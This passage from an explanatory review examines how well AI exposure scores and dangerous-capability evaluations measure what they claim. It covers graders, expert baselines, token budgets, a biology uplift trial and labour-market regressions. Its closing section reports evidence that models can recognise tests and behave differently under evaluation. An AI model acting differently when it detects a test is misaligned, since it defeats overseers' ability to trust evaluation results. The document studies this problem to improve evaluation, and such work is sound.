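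The raters matter much more in the second case because controlling for remote work removes much of what they agree on. Exposure and suitability for remote work correlate at 0.82 across occupations, so the control leaves only about a third of the variation in exposure (1 − 0.82² ≈ 0.33). The nine models all rate desk jobs as exposed, but their ratings differ on which desk jobs are more exposed than others, and this is the variation that remains. Similarly, when Henseke and colleagues used their scores to predict which workers report using AI, adding nine older exposure measures as controls raised the raters' share of the variance from 38% to 53%. A good control variable can therefore make a comparison fairer while making the result more dependent on the rater.

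The raters' share can be large even when the sign of the effect is clear. In the main analysis of new adverts, it was already 92% before controlling for remote work, although all nine estimates were negative. The share was high because the raters disagreed about the size of the fall, while sampling error was small with more than a million observations.

Henseke and colleagues call their use of Rubin's formula a heuristic. In its original setting, a statistician fills in missing data several times with random draws from a statistical model, and the spread of the results has a definite meaning. Henseke and colleagues instead chose their nine language models to cover different vendors and versions. Because the models are not random draws, the pooled interval is not guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time. Nine near-identical models would have produced a narrower interval, and adding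 one unusual model would have widened it, with no new information about jobs in either case. The interval also doesn't account for bias that all nine models share, which shifts every coefficient without adding to the spread between them. Henseke and colleagues therefore report the range across the nine models next to every pooled figure, and treat the separate results as the main evidence on how much the rater matters.

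## How much do dangerous-capability results depend on the judges and testers?

A script can score many capability tests, but people still decide which answers are correct, which experts to compare the model with, how long the model may work, and what its score implies about risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) lists what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests, and much of the list concerns choices like these.

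### Answer keys

Scoring answers with a script still requires someone to write the correct answers. Developers often keep their hazardous questions private, so the best figures on answer keys come from ordinary science benchmarks. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a multiple-choice chemistry test, eight chemists answered 600 of the questions without seeing the papers they were based on. On average, a chemist picked the official answer 73.3% of the time. But the official answer was the most common choice on 99.7% of the questions, and at least five of the eight chemists chose it on 94.0%. The key therefore matches the consensus well, but a key written by one of these chemists alone would have differed from it on about a quarter of the questions.

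Correct answers are harder to establish in biological data analysis. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a manual check of the biology benchmark BixBench that found questions that depend on interpretation, questions that should accept a range of answers, and doubtful answer keys. Rerunning the official analysis doesn't settle these cases, because that analysis may have used the wrong samples. OpenAI asked expert reviewers whether the tasks in its own life-science benchmark were scientifically grounded and answerable. They agreed 96.5% of the time, but strongly agreed only 77.1% of the time.

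When a model loses a mark, the model may be wrong, the grader may have failed to recognise a correct answer, or the question or key may be faulty. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts sort apparent failures into these categories. Rule-based graders, for example, sometimes reject a correct formula because it is written differently from the equivalent formula in the key. Only the model's own errors are evidence about its ability, and the other two kinds of failure make a capable model look weaker than it is.

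Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on five of 100 questions. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly loses about three points to these errors, while a model that answers all of them correctly loses five, and the errors account for all of its apparent failures. This is a practical concern in biology, where Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about new models.

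### Expert baselines

A score of 45% on a virology test means little without knowing how people score. The usual comparison is with experts, but "expert level" can mean several things. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks about experiments that have gone wrong. Cai reports in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that GPT-4o matched the median virologist on questions from the virologist's own specialty. METR (2026) notes that a later model, o3, beat 94% of virologists. A developer could have claimed expert-level performance for either model, depending on which virologists it chose as the standard.

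Results also depend on the conditions experts work under. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. On the virology test, the novices scored 0.277 and the experts 0.222. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study gave novices ample time, up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Only ten novices, from non-science backgrounds, took these question-and-answer tests.

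A lead of 5.5 points under unequal conditions is weak evidence that a novice with AI is better than a virologist. The same study's comparison between novices is much more convincing. They scored 0.277 on the virology test with AI and 0.051 without it, a gap too large for differences in expert recruitment to matter.

Readers of developers' reports often can't make this kind of check. McCaslin and colleagues point out that some reports describe a model as above the human average without saying how expert the humans were. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro to illustrate how more information about human baselines would help readers interpret its scores.

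### Graders

Open-ended answers are harder to score. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological misuse, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the grader. The grader gave each model two scores out of 100: a defence score for resisting repeated attempts to extract harmful help, and a harm score for how usable its answers would be to an attacker. Three specialists then scored 50 of the conversations and 50 of the answers, without knowing which model had produced them or how GPT-4o-mini had scored them.

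The specialists agreed closely, with intraclass correlations of 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm. GPT-4o-mini ranked the items in a broadly similar order (rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63), but its scores averaged 23.8 points higher than theirs for defence and 18.4 points higher for harm. Higher defence scores make a model look safer, while higher harm scores make it look more dangerous. Subtracting a constant wouldn't correct the defence scores, because the gap was 17 points for conversations that GPT-4o-mini classified as safe and 40 points for those it classified as unsafe.

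Jin and colleagues therefore use the grader to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. GPT-4o-mini gave the twelve models harm scores between 69.3 and 78.0, which fell to between 51.5 and 56.1 after calibration to the specialists' scores. With a regulatory limit of 60, every model would have been over the limit before calibration and under it afterwards.

Even the ranking isn't very secure. On individual answers, five other models' harm scores had correlations of only 0.42 to 0.58 with GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini also scored answers from OpenAI's own models 7.9 points higher than the other graders did on average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other companies' models. Since all twelve models are within nine points of each other, that could easily change the order. (In this case, the grader's apparent preference for its relatives makes them look more dangerous.)

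Language models can also grade much as an expert does. *SecRespond* (2026) tested AI agents on investigating computer systems after a break-in, and three language models graded the agents' work at a series of checkpoints. When a security expert graded a sample of 60 checkpoints, the weighted kappa between the expert and the models was 0.94, and their scores were within one point 98% of the time. The models were slightly stricter than the expert. Graders can probably agree more easily on whether an investigator has met a specific checkpoint than on how useful a chemistry answer would be to a criminal, just as exposure raters agree more on concrete questions. However, a comparison with one expert can't show whether a second expert would have agreed.

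Some researchers require only that a model agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of experiment planning, experts' scores correlated with a model's at 0.59 and 0.72, and with each other at 0.65. That is a reasonable case for replacing a human grader with a model, but it doesn't make either grader's scores precise.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) reports a similar level of agreement, but one of its two graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of the sampled responses. If a grader mostly refuses to score the most harmful answers, its average will leave out the cases evaluators care about most.

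### From results to a verdict

Even perfectly accurate grades don't determine whether a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Biodefence experts graded the plans with a detailed rubric, and participants who could use Claude Opus 4 did much better than those with only the internet. An earlier laboratory pilot with eight people found no uplift, although all of them did surprisingly well.

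Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards for Opus 4 because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company calling this step "precautionary and provisional", meaning that no particular score triggered it. Someone had to weigh written plans against a tiny laboratory study and decide how much confidence was enough, and another group could have interpreted the same results differently.

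In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) measured how much a verdict can depend on how strictly the evidence is scored. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control. Three of the researchers independently rated the validity of each study, settled disagreements by majority vote, and used fixed rules to turn the ratings into verdicts. The verdict on situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) was the most sensitive of the eight. It was "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring of the same studies would have made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible".

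McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers say which results would rule a capability in or out, whether they registered those conditions in advance, and whether anyone disagreed about the interpretation. Interpreting the results would still require judgement, but readers could see whether a developer had changed the conditions after learning the score.

### Forecasting a laboratory trial

Experts' judgements about AI and biology are rarely checked against an outcome, but a trial in the summer of 2025 made such a check possible. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran to see whether AI models help novices with laboratory work related to making a virus. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only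 the internet completed them (6.6%), as did four of the 77 who also had AI models (5.2%).

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people before they knew the trial's results. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The trial's designers had also made assumptions about success rates when they chose the sample size.

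| | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and virologists were furthest away, with the biosecurity experts' medians in between. None of the 15 most accurate forecasters was a virologist. The groups are small, though, and Parry and colleagues describe the differences between them as noisy. In their earlier tournament, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

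The last column of the table suggests that the virologists' main mistake was to greatly overestimate how many beginners would succeed in a laboratory at all, rather than how much AI would help them. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, the smallest relative increase in the table. Perhaps people who have done this work for years underestimate how hard it is to learn.

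The forecasts seem to share a bias, since the median from every group of forecasters was too high in both arms of the trial. Surveying another thousand people in the same proportions would only have given a more precise estimate of the panel's opinion, which was a success rate of about 27% for the AI group. Replacing the virologists with superforecasters would have helped, but even they expected three times the AI group's actual success rate.

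Nine successes in one trial may be too few to show that experts generally overestimate AI, and luck could explain some of the gap between the forecasts and the results. If the true success rate with the internet alone had been 12%, as the median forecaster predicted, five or fewer of the 76 participants would still have succeeded about 9% of the time. But luck is a poor explanation for the AI group's result. If that group's true rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. At the 16% that superforecasters predicted, it would have been about 0.4%.

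The trial's results are more consistent with the forecasts of AI's *relative* benefit. Hong and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates (0.24 to 2.62) includes the 2.25 implied by the forecasters' medians. The trial shows that the forecasters expected far too many successes, but it doesn't rule out that AI doubles a novice's small chance of succeeding.

Another problem is that all 77 forecasts were about the same trial. If the forecasters misjudged how strict its success criteria were, or how much a beginner can do in eight weeks, they would all have been wrong for reasons that might not apply to another trial. As evidence of a general tendency, the forecasts are therefore closer to one observation than to 77. Hong and colleagues report that one of the three tasks, cell culture, was easier than expected for people without AI, so even within this trial the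 errors didn't all go the same way.

Evidence from other fields makes a general tendency to overestimate effects more plausible. *Forecasting Social Science* covers 100 forecasting projects, 66 of which have results, and finds that forecasters overestimate treatment effects on average, but that the average forecast still predicts the actual effect quite well. So expert forecasts might be useful for deciding which of several risks to test in a trial, even if the predicted effect sizes should not be taken literally.

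Learning the results changed the forecasters' views of the wider risk only a little. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey three months later, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

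This small change may be reasonable, because whether novices can do the laboratory work is only one of many things that affect the chance of an outbreak. The forecasters did treat the trial as relevant, since their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found 25% success with AI and 5% without.

Their estimates also moved closer together after the first survey, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so this isn't a sign of accuracy. An event with a 0.2% probability of happening in 2028 almost certainly won't happen that year, and nobody will be able to tell from its absence whether 0.2% was a better estimate than 0.02% or 1%.

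### When experts underestimate AI

Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises an earlier survey in which 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters predicted when AI would match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most thought it would happen after 2030, but o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

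Most of the expert panel therefore underestimated how well models would answer questions about laboratory work, and most overestimated how much models would help beginners do it.

The two surveys' forecasts are also hard to reconcile. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI had met that condition by the time of the trial survey, yet the median forecaster in that survey still gave 0.3% for a very similar event. The surveys had different participants, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But a developer relying on the first panel's conditional forecast would have concluded that the risk had risen fivefold, and the second panel's answers show no such rise.

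### How much elicitation is enough

Forecasters who overestimate AI make a model look more dangerous than it is, while weak elicitation makes it look safer. One of the simplest limits on elicitation is the number of tokens (pieces of text) a model can read and write while working on a task.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how much this limit matters. It uses a "time horizon", the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher budget also made progress among models from the past year look faster. The trend was about 60% steeper, enough to turn a doubling time of five months into about three.

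A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because they need the most tokens. In one simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at 50 million tokens cost about $10, which an attacker could easily afford. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Those two results could fall on different sides of a capability threshold.

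More tokens don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by government testers, found that one model gained almost nothing on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, when its budget doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. AISI's gains, however, come from a twentyfold increase. AISI found that each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points, so in its 5%-to-30% example one doubling would add only about five points, which testers could easily miss among random variation. AISI also found real plateaus on a medical benchmark, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

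McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, show that the number of attempts also matters. They let models resubmit answers up to 999 times, both with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. Resubmitting raised scores on all five benchmarks where they tested it, and feedback helped most on a test of expert knowledge and one of software engineering.

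It isn't obvious how many attempts a safety test should allow. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent try will succeed at least once in 14 tries about half the time. Counting any success across repeated tries may be a fair measure of the danger in a network attack, since an intruder can often see whether an attack has worked and try again (although failures may alert the defenders). Someone growing a virus might wait days to learn that a step has failed, so a biology test that corrects the model immediately after every wrong answer could overstate what the model would contribute in a laboratory.

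Evaluators also have to decide how skilled a user to assume. Zhang and colleagues' novices often did worse with AI models than the models did alone, scoring 0.253 on a molecular biology test, for example, compared with 0.492 for the models. In the Active Site trial, participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis. More skilled users might have succeeded more often. If so, the forecasters misjudged the users more than the models. However, Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says it is still unknown whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

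Outside testers may have little time to try any of this. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers who can't run every task with a large token budget can still plot the success rate against tokens used. If the curve is flat by the end, more tokens alone are unlikely to change the result much. If it is still rising, the score is only a lower bound, and a developer shouldn't use it to rule out a capability.

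## Do the scores measure what they are named for?

Good raters and thorough testing make a score more precise, but it can still measure the wrong thing. An exposure score might mostly reflect how much desk work a job involves, and a biology test might mostly reflect how good a model is at exams. To find out, researchers have to compare the score with measures of whatever else it might reflect.

### Exposure and cognitive work

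Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared three exposure scores across 773 occupations with simple indices of how much cognitive and manual ability each job demands. The three were the ability-based score of Felten and colleagues, the GPT-4 score of Eloundou and colleagues, and Webb's patent-based score.

The first two scores correlate strongly with these indices. The ability-based score correlates at 0.85 with cognitive ability and −0.91 with manual ability, and the Eloundou score at 0.70 and −0.83. Both correlate at only about −0.3 with routine task intensity, an older measure of how much a job follows set procedures. The ability-based score combines at least ten applications of AI, but a single dimension accounts for about 88% of the variation across them, so the individual applications add little information.

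Rai also found that jobs with higher scores on either measure pay more. Once Rai controls for cognitive content, the more exposed jobs pay less. The same control nearly eliminates "AI foresight", a much-cited pattern in which the wages of more and less exposed jobs diverged before ChatGPT existed. Controlling for routine work has little effect on either result.

A valid score for language models *should* correlate with cognitive content, because these models work with text and can't do manual work. Rai's conclusion that the two scores largely relabel cognitive content is therefore partly right, but the scores may also contain something else, and Rai's correlations allow a rough check. If the scores had only cognitive ability in common, they would correlate at about 0.60, the product of their correlations with the cognitive index (0.85 × 0.70), but they correlate at 0.86. Their correlation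 is still about 0.70 with the cognitive index held constant, and about 0.45 with the manual index held constant instead. The scores therefore share something beyond each index, although it could be a common stereotype of office work as easily as a real sensitivity to AI.

Webb's score has no such overlap. It correlates at 0.13 with cognitive content, and its modest wage associations don't reverse under the control. But it is almost unrelated to the other two exposure scores (0.03 and −0.03). A good measure should differ from measures of other things and agree with measures of the same thing. Webb's score meets only the first condition, unless the other two scores are at fault. Random numbers would also meet that first condition. Rai notes that its own construct validity is untested.

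The scores can still serve their original purpose. Cohere (2026) describes the Eloundou scores as measures of technical feasibility, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* points out that neither they nor the ability-based scores measure deployment or job loss. For an economist who wants to know which jobs a language model could help with, it may be enough to learn that they are mostly cognitive jobs. But when economists use the scores to explain what later happened to those jobs, anything else that happened to cognitive work will look like an effect of AI.

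### Exposure and remote work

One change in cognitive work was the move out of the office. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) measures each occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its 2021–22 job adverts that offered remote or hybrid arrangements. This share has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the Eloundou score. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors near the bottom.

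Lambert and Schindler studied why junior workers' share of new hires has fallen since 2022, a decline that several studies had blamed on AI. They used records of 243 million hires and 407 million job adverts from the US, UK, Canada and Australia. They related the decline to each kind of exposure separately, then to both in one regression. The figures below show the fall in the junior share of hires after 2022, in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure.

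| Exposure | How the data are grouped | On its own | With the other exposure included |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | State and occupation | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work | State and occupation | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI | Firm and occupational group | −1.59 | −0.45 |
| Remote work | Firm and occupational group | −1.88 | −1.57 |

Each exposure looks important on its own, but only remote work keeps most of its effect when both are in the regression. A standard formula shows where the rest of the AI effect went:

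AI coefficient on its own = a + r × h

Here a and h are the coefficients on AI and remote work when both are included, and r is the strength of the link between the two exposures. The figures grouped by state and occupation fit an r of about 0.66. For AI, the formula then gives −0.41 + 0.66 × (−1.42), or −1.35, close to the published −1.34. About 70% of AI's apparent effect therefore comes from its overlap with remote work. The same calculation for remote work gives −1.69, and only 16% of that comes from its overlap with AI.

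A plausible mechanism is that remote juniors are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, which makes them a worse investment for an employer. Lambert and Schindler cite a study in which engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback. They also compared firms with similar mixes of occupations and found that those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 later shifted away from junior workers by about 1 to 1.3 percentage points more than those that had not.

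The result holds up well under different measures. The remote-work coefficient was larger than the AI coefficient in 21 of 24 combinations of exposure measures, outcomes and groupings. In simulations where AI caused the whole decline but the AI score was half noise, the analysis wrongly attributed the decline to remote work only 4.8% of the time. However, the simulations assume purely random noise, so they don't cover the kind of error Yin and colleagues found, which is concentrated in particular jobs.

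The comparison also slightly favours remote work, because Lambert and Schindler's remote-work measure records what employers offered, while the AI measure records GPT-4's ratings of what a language model could do. A measure of behaviour will often predict better than a measure of potential, even if both technologies matter equally. Lambert and Schindler say that no measure of actual AI adoption exists on a comparable scale, and they don't claim to have ruled out large effects of AI on the labour market.

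Remote work is only one of the rival explanations. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* lists several forces that affected the same white-collar occupations from early 2022, including the end of a pandemic hiring boom in the information sector. Job adverts for software developers peaked early that year, months before ChatGPT's release.

### When a control removes a real effect

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, reached a different result with payroll records. They compared employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then added controls, including Lambert and Schindler's remote-work measure.

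| Control | Gap between most and least exposed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work (Lambert and Schindler's measure) | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Remote work explains little of the gap here. Young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job adverts. The two teams also define "junior" differently, one by role and the other by age.

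Controlling for the share of graduates, however, halves the gap, and with all three controls the remaining 8 points are no longer statistically significant. But a job's share of graduates may partly measure how much of its work AI can do, because language models are best at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't conclude that half the effect was spurious. They say the estimates with and without the control "bracket a range".

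Regressions can't settle this. Suppose AI cuts junior hiring by 10% in every cognitive job and has no effect elsewhere. Exposure scores will predict the fall. But if an economist adds a control for cognitive work, the coefficient on exposure drops to zero, because hiring fell equally in all cognitive jobs, whatever their scores. The economist would conclude that AI had no effect, although it caused the entire fall. Now suppose that a recession in office work caused the same fall and AI had no effect. The hiring data, scores and regression results would be identical. The economist's conclusion would now be correct, but only evidence from outside the regression could show which case had occurred.

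Remote work may also be partly the wrong kind of control. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, used differences in how much pressure firms faced from competing employers to offer remote work. A 10-point rise in a firm's share of remote job adverts in 2021–22 raised the share of its adverts mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 by 0.4 points. So remote work may have affected junior hiring partly because remote firms adopted AI sooner. A regression that measures AI only by an occupation's technical potential would attribute that part of the effect to remote work.

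Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026) argues that when offices closed, firms moved informal routines into tickets, shared documents and message threads, which AI systems can read. In its account, remote work harmed entry-level jobs first, and AI then harmed them further. But the newsletter concedes that the timing doesn't fit well with AI being the main cause, since only 5.4% of US firms had adopted it by early 2024.

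The most useful evidence would be differences among desk jobs that AI would cause but other factors, such as remote work or education, would not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. They separated jobs where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks from jobs where they mostly use it as an aid. Employment of young workers fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of automation, but had no significant relationship with use as an aid. It isn't obvious why remote work or education would produce that pattern, although this regression didn't control for either.

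Other studies are split. *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, finds a drop in early-career hiring in AI-exposed industries around ChatGPT's release, but also some evidence of earlier shifts at the start of the pandemic. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists other work that finds no distinct decline, and calls both the size of the effect and its cause unresolved. The exposure scores seem reasonable for identifying jobs that involve work language models could do, but they are much weaker for identifying jobs that AI has changed.

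### One general ability behind many tests

General ability plays the same role in capability tests as cognitive content does in exposure measures. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, so a high biology score could mean that a model is unusually good at biology or just that it is generally capable.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard with twelve benchmarks. Eight cover subjects such as academic knowledge and scientific coding, and four cover paid professional work or work with software tools. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between many tests. Across the 96 model configurations with complete scores, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the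 benchmarks share. A model's release date predicted about half the variation in this factor.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar dominant factor on an older leaderboard, where it mostly reflected the models' size. Kearns argues that the analysis should treat size as a cause of capabilities rather than as a capability itself. In the resulting statistical model, size influences several capabilities, which determine the benchmark scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappears, and the estimated capabilities predict scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than existing methods based on scaling laws do.

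The number of abilities researchers find depends partly on their method. Zhu mentions one study that found three abilities in 29 models and another that found eight in 60. So one dominant factor doesn't prove that only one ability exists. If developers improve their models' chemistry, coding and reading at the same time, these abilities will correlate closely across models even if they have little to do with each other.

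Zhu's results also leave little room for a specialised score. A simple average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in a held-back professional-work benchmark, and summarising them with three factors raised this to 81%. The remaining variation is random error or something peculiar to the benchmark. The gain from extra factors was statistically clear with the best-fitting methods, but it reversed with another family of methods that fitted less well.

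None of the twelve benchmarks is a dangerous-capability test, so the figures might differ for tests of virology or hacking. A domain score should add the most information when a developer has deliberately separated a skill from general ability, such as by training a model on biological data or removing hazardous knowledge from it. With an ordinary new model, evaluators may learn little from a rise in the biology score that they couldn't have guessed from the model's other scores.

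That isn't necessarily a reason to ignore the biology score. A generally capable model may be dangerous *because* it is generally capable, just as AI may affect cognitive jobs because they are cognitive. But the developer would then have learned of the danger from the model's general ability, and the specialised test would have added very little.

### What does a domain score add?

The direct way to find out is to test for incremental validity. Researchers need an outcome that they measure separately from both scores, such as how much of a laboratory procedure novices complete with each model's help. They first predict it from general ability alone:

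outcome = a + b × general ability

They then add the domain score:

outcome = a + b × general ability + c × domain score

If the second equation predicts better, ideally for models that the researchers didn't use to fit it, then the domain score contains useful information of its own. With two predictors, the gain in the share of variation explained is

gain = (r(y,d) − r(y,g) × r(g,d))² / (1 − r(g,d)²)

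where r is a correlation, y is the outcome, g is general ability and d is the domain score.

Suppose a virology score and a general index each correlate at 0.6 with novices' success and at 0.8 with each other. The virology score alone explains 36% of the variation in success, but adding it to the general index explains only (0.6 − 0.48)²/0.36, or 4 percentage points, more. If the virology score's correlation with success were 0.48, it would still explain 23% of the variation alone but would add nothing to the general index.

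Frank and colleagues ran a test of this kind on exposure scores, using unemployment risk as the outcome, and found that the scores added some predictive power. The test is much harder to run for dangerous capabilities. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point gain in the example, researchers would need outcomes for about 120 models, and nobody is going to run that many laboratory trials.

Zhu therefore suggests a substitute that uses only benchmark scores. Someone with a new benchmark first adjusts all the scores for release date and checks whether the new benchmark forms a factor of its own. They then check whether several factors drawn from the other benchmarks predict its scores better than a single average does. A benchmark that fails both tests is probably just measuring the general progress of AI. Developers could do this now with few resources. But Zhu acknowledges that passing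 wouldn't show that a score predicts anything outside the leaderboard, which is what matters for a biology test.

### The dispute over biology benchmarks

Critics of biology benchmarks argue that these tests leave out what makes weapons hard to build. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) describe a chain of stages from a harmful intention to the release of a biological agent. They point out that information is only an early part of this chain, and that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They knew of no empirical study that connected better access to information with success at the later stages. They concluded that the language models of 2024 posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is now dated, but their argument that evaluators should study the whole chain doesn't depend on it.

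Ho and Berg reported in June 2025 that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Some of these question sets are poor proxies for biological risk. One popular benchmark asks models to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. Another resembles a science quiz. Ho and Berg rate the Virology Capabilities Test more highly because it asks about practical troubleshooting, but no written test covers manual skill or access to a laboratory.

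They don't think these objections settle the matter. Virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others, and quite a few people already have access to laboratories. They think the tests provide weak evidence of danger but leave too much uncertainty to dismiss it, and that Anthropic was therefore largely right to adopt stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

SecureBio, which makes the Virology Capabilities Test, defends such tests in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. It accepts that evaluators poorly understand the link between test scores and potential harm, and that laboratory trials are stronger evidence. But a good trial costs millions of dollars, and researchers might manage one a year. A benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands to develop and much less to run on each new model. SecureBio compares benchmarks to test-tube studies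 in drug development, which are a necessary step even though they are no substitute for clinical trials. A poor result despite good elicitation can also help to rule out a capability.

The last of these arguments was the strongest, but progress in AI has weakened it the most, because by mid-2025 models had passed expert baselines on most of the public biology benchmarks. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that evaluators put the chance of a dangerous capability at 20%. If a model that has the capability passes the test 99% of the time, and a model without it now passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance only to about 22%. A failure would still be very informative, but a leading model will hardly ever fail. Evaluators can still use the old benchmarks to rule out capabilities in weaker models, but they need harder tests for the leading ones.

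A score above the experts' does not prove that the model can do what a virologist can do. A virologist who answers troubleshooting questions well has usually spent years at the bench, so among people the score is indirect evidence of manual skill. A language model can get the same answers right without any such experience, and the user has to do the lab work. A test that is valid for comparing virologists may therefore not be valid for comparing a virologist with a model.

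The arguments from cost and repeatability still hold, but less strongly. Running a test on every new model is useful only while the scores still differ, and they differ less as they approach the maximum. SecureBio replies that test makers can keep producing harder benchmarks, and that evaluators will have a continuous record if each new benchmark overlaps with the last for a few generations of models. That is fair, but a record of test performance would not show how much a given improvement helps an attacker.

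SecureBio proposes finding "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that rise and fall with the help people actually get in laboratory trials. Vaccine researchers do something similar when they use antibody levels to estimate protection without running a new trial each time. If this worked, a few expensive trials could help researchers interpret many cheap tests. But researchers need to observe some uplift before they can find its correlates, and the Active Site trial, the only large one so far, found no significant uplift in its main outcome. For now, they could study the trial's conversation logs to see where a model's advice failed and check whether a benchmark detects the same weakness, although this would not give them a formula for converting scores into risk.

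### Models that recognise a test

All of these problems would exist even if models behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, review evidence that current models can distinguish tests from ordinary use and may behave differently as a result. They treat this as a problem of construct validity, because a test result that is supposed to describe the model may partly describe its response to the test. Their argument requires only that models' behaviour depends on whether a situation looks like a test, not that models are aware of anything in a philosophical sense.

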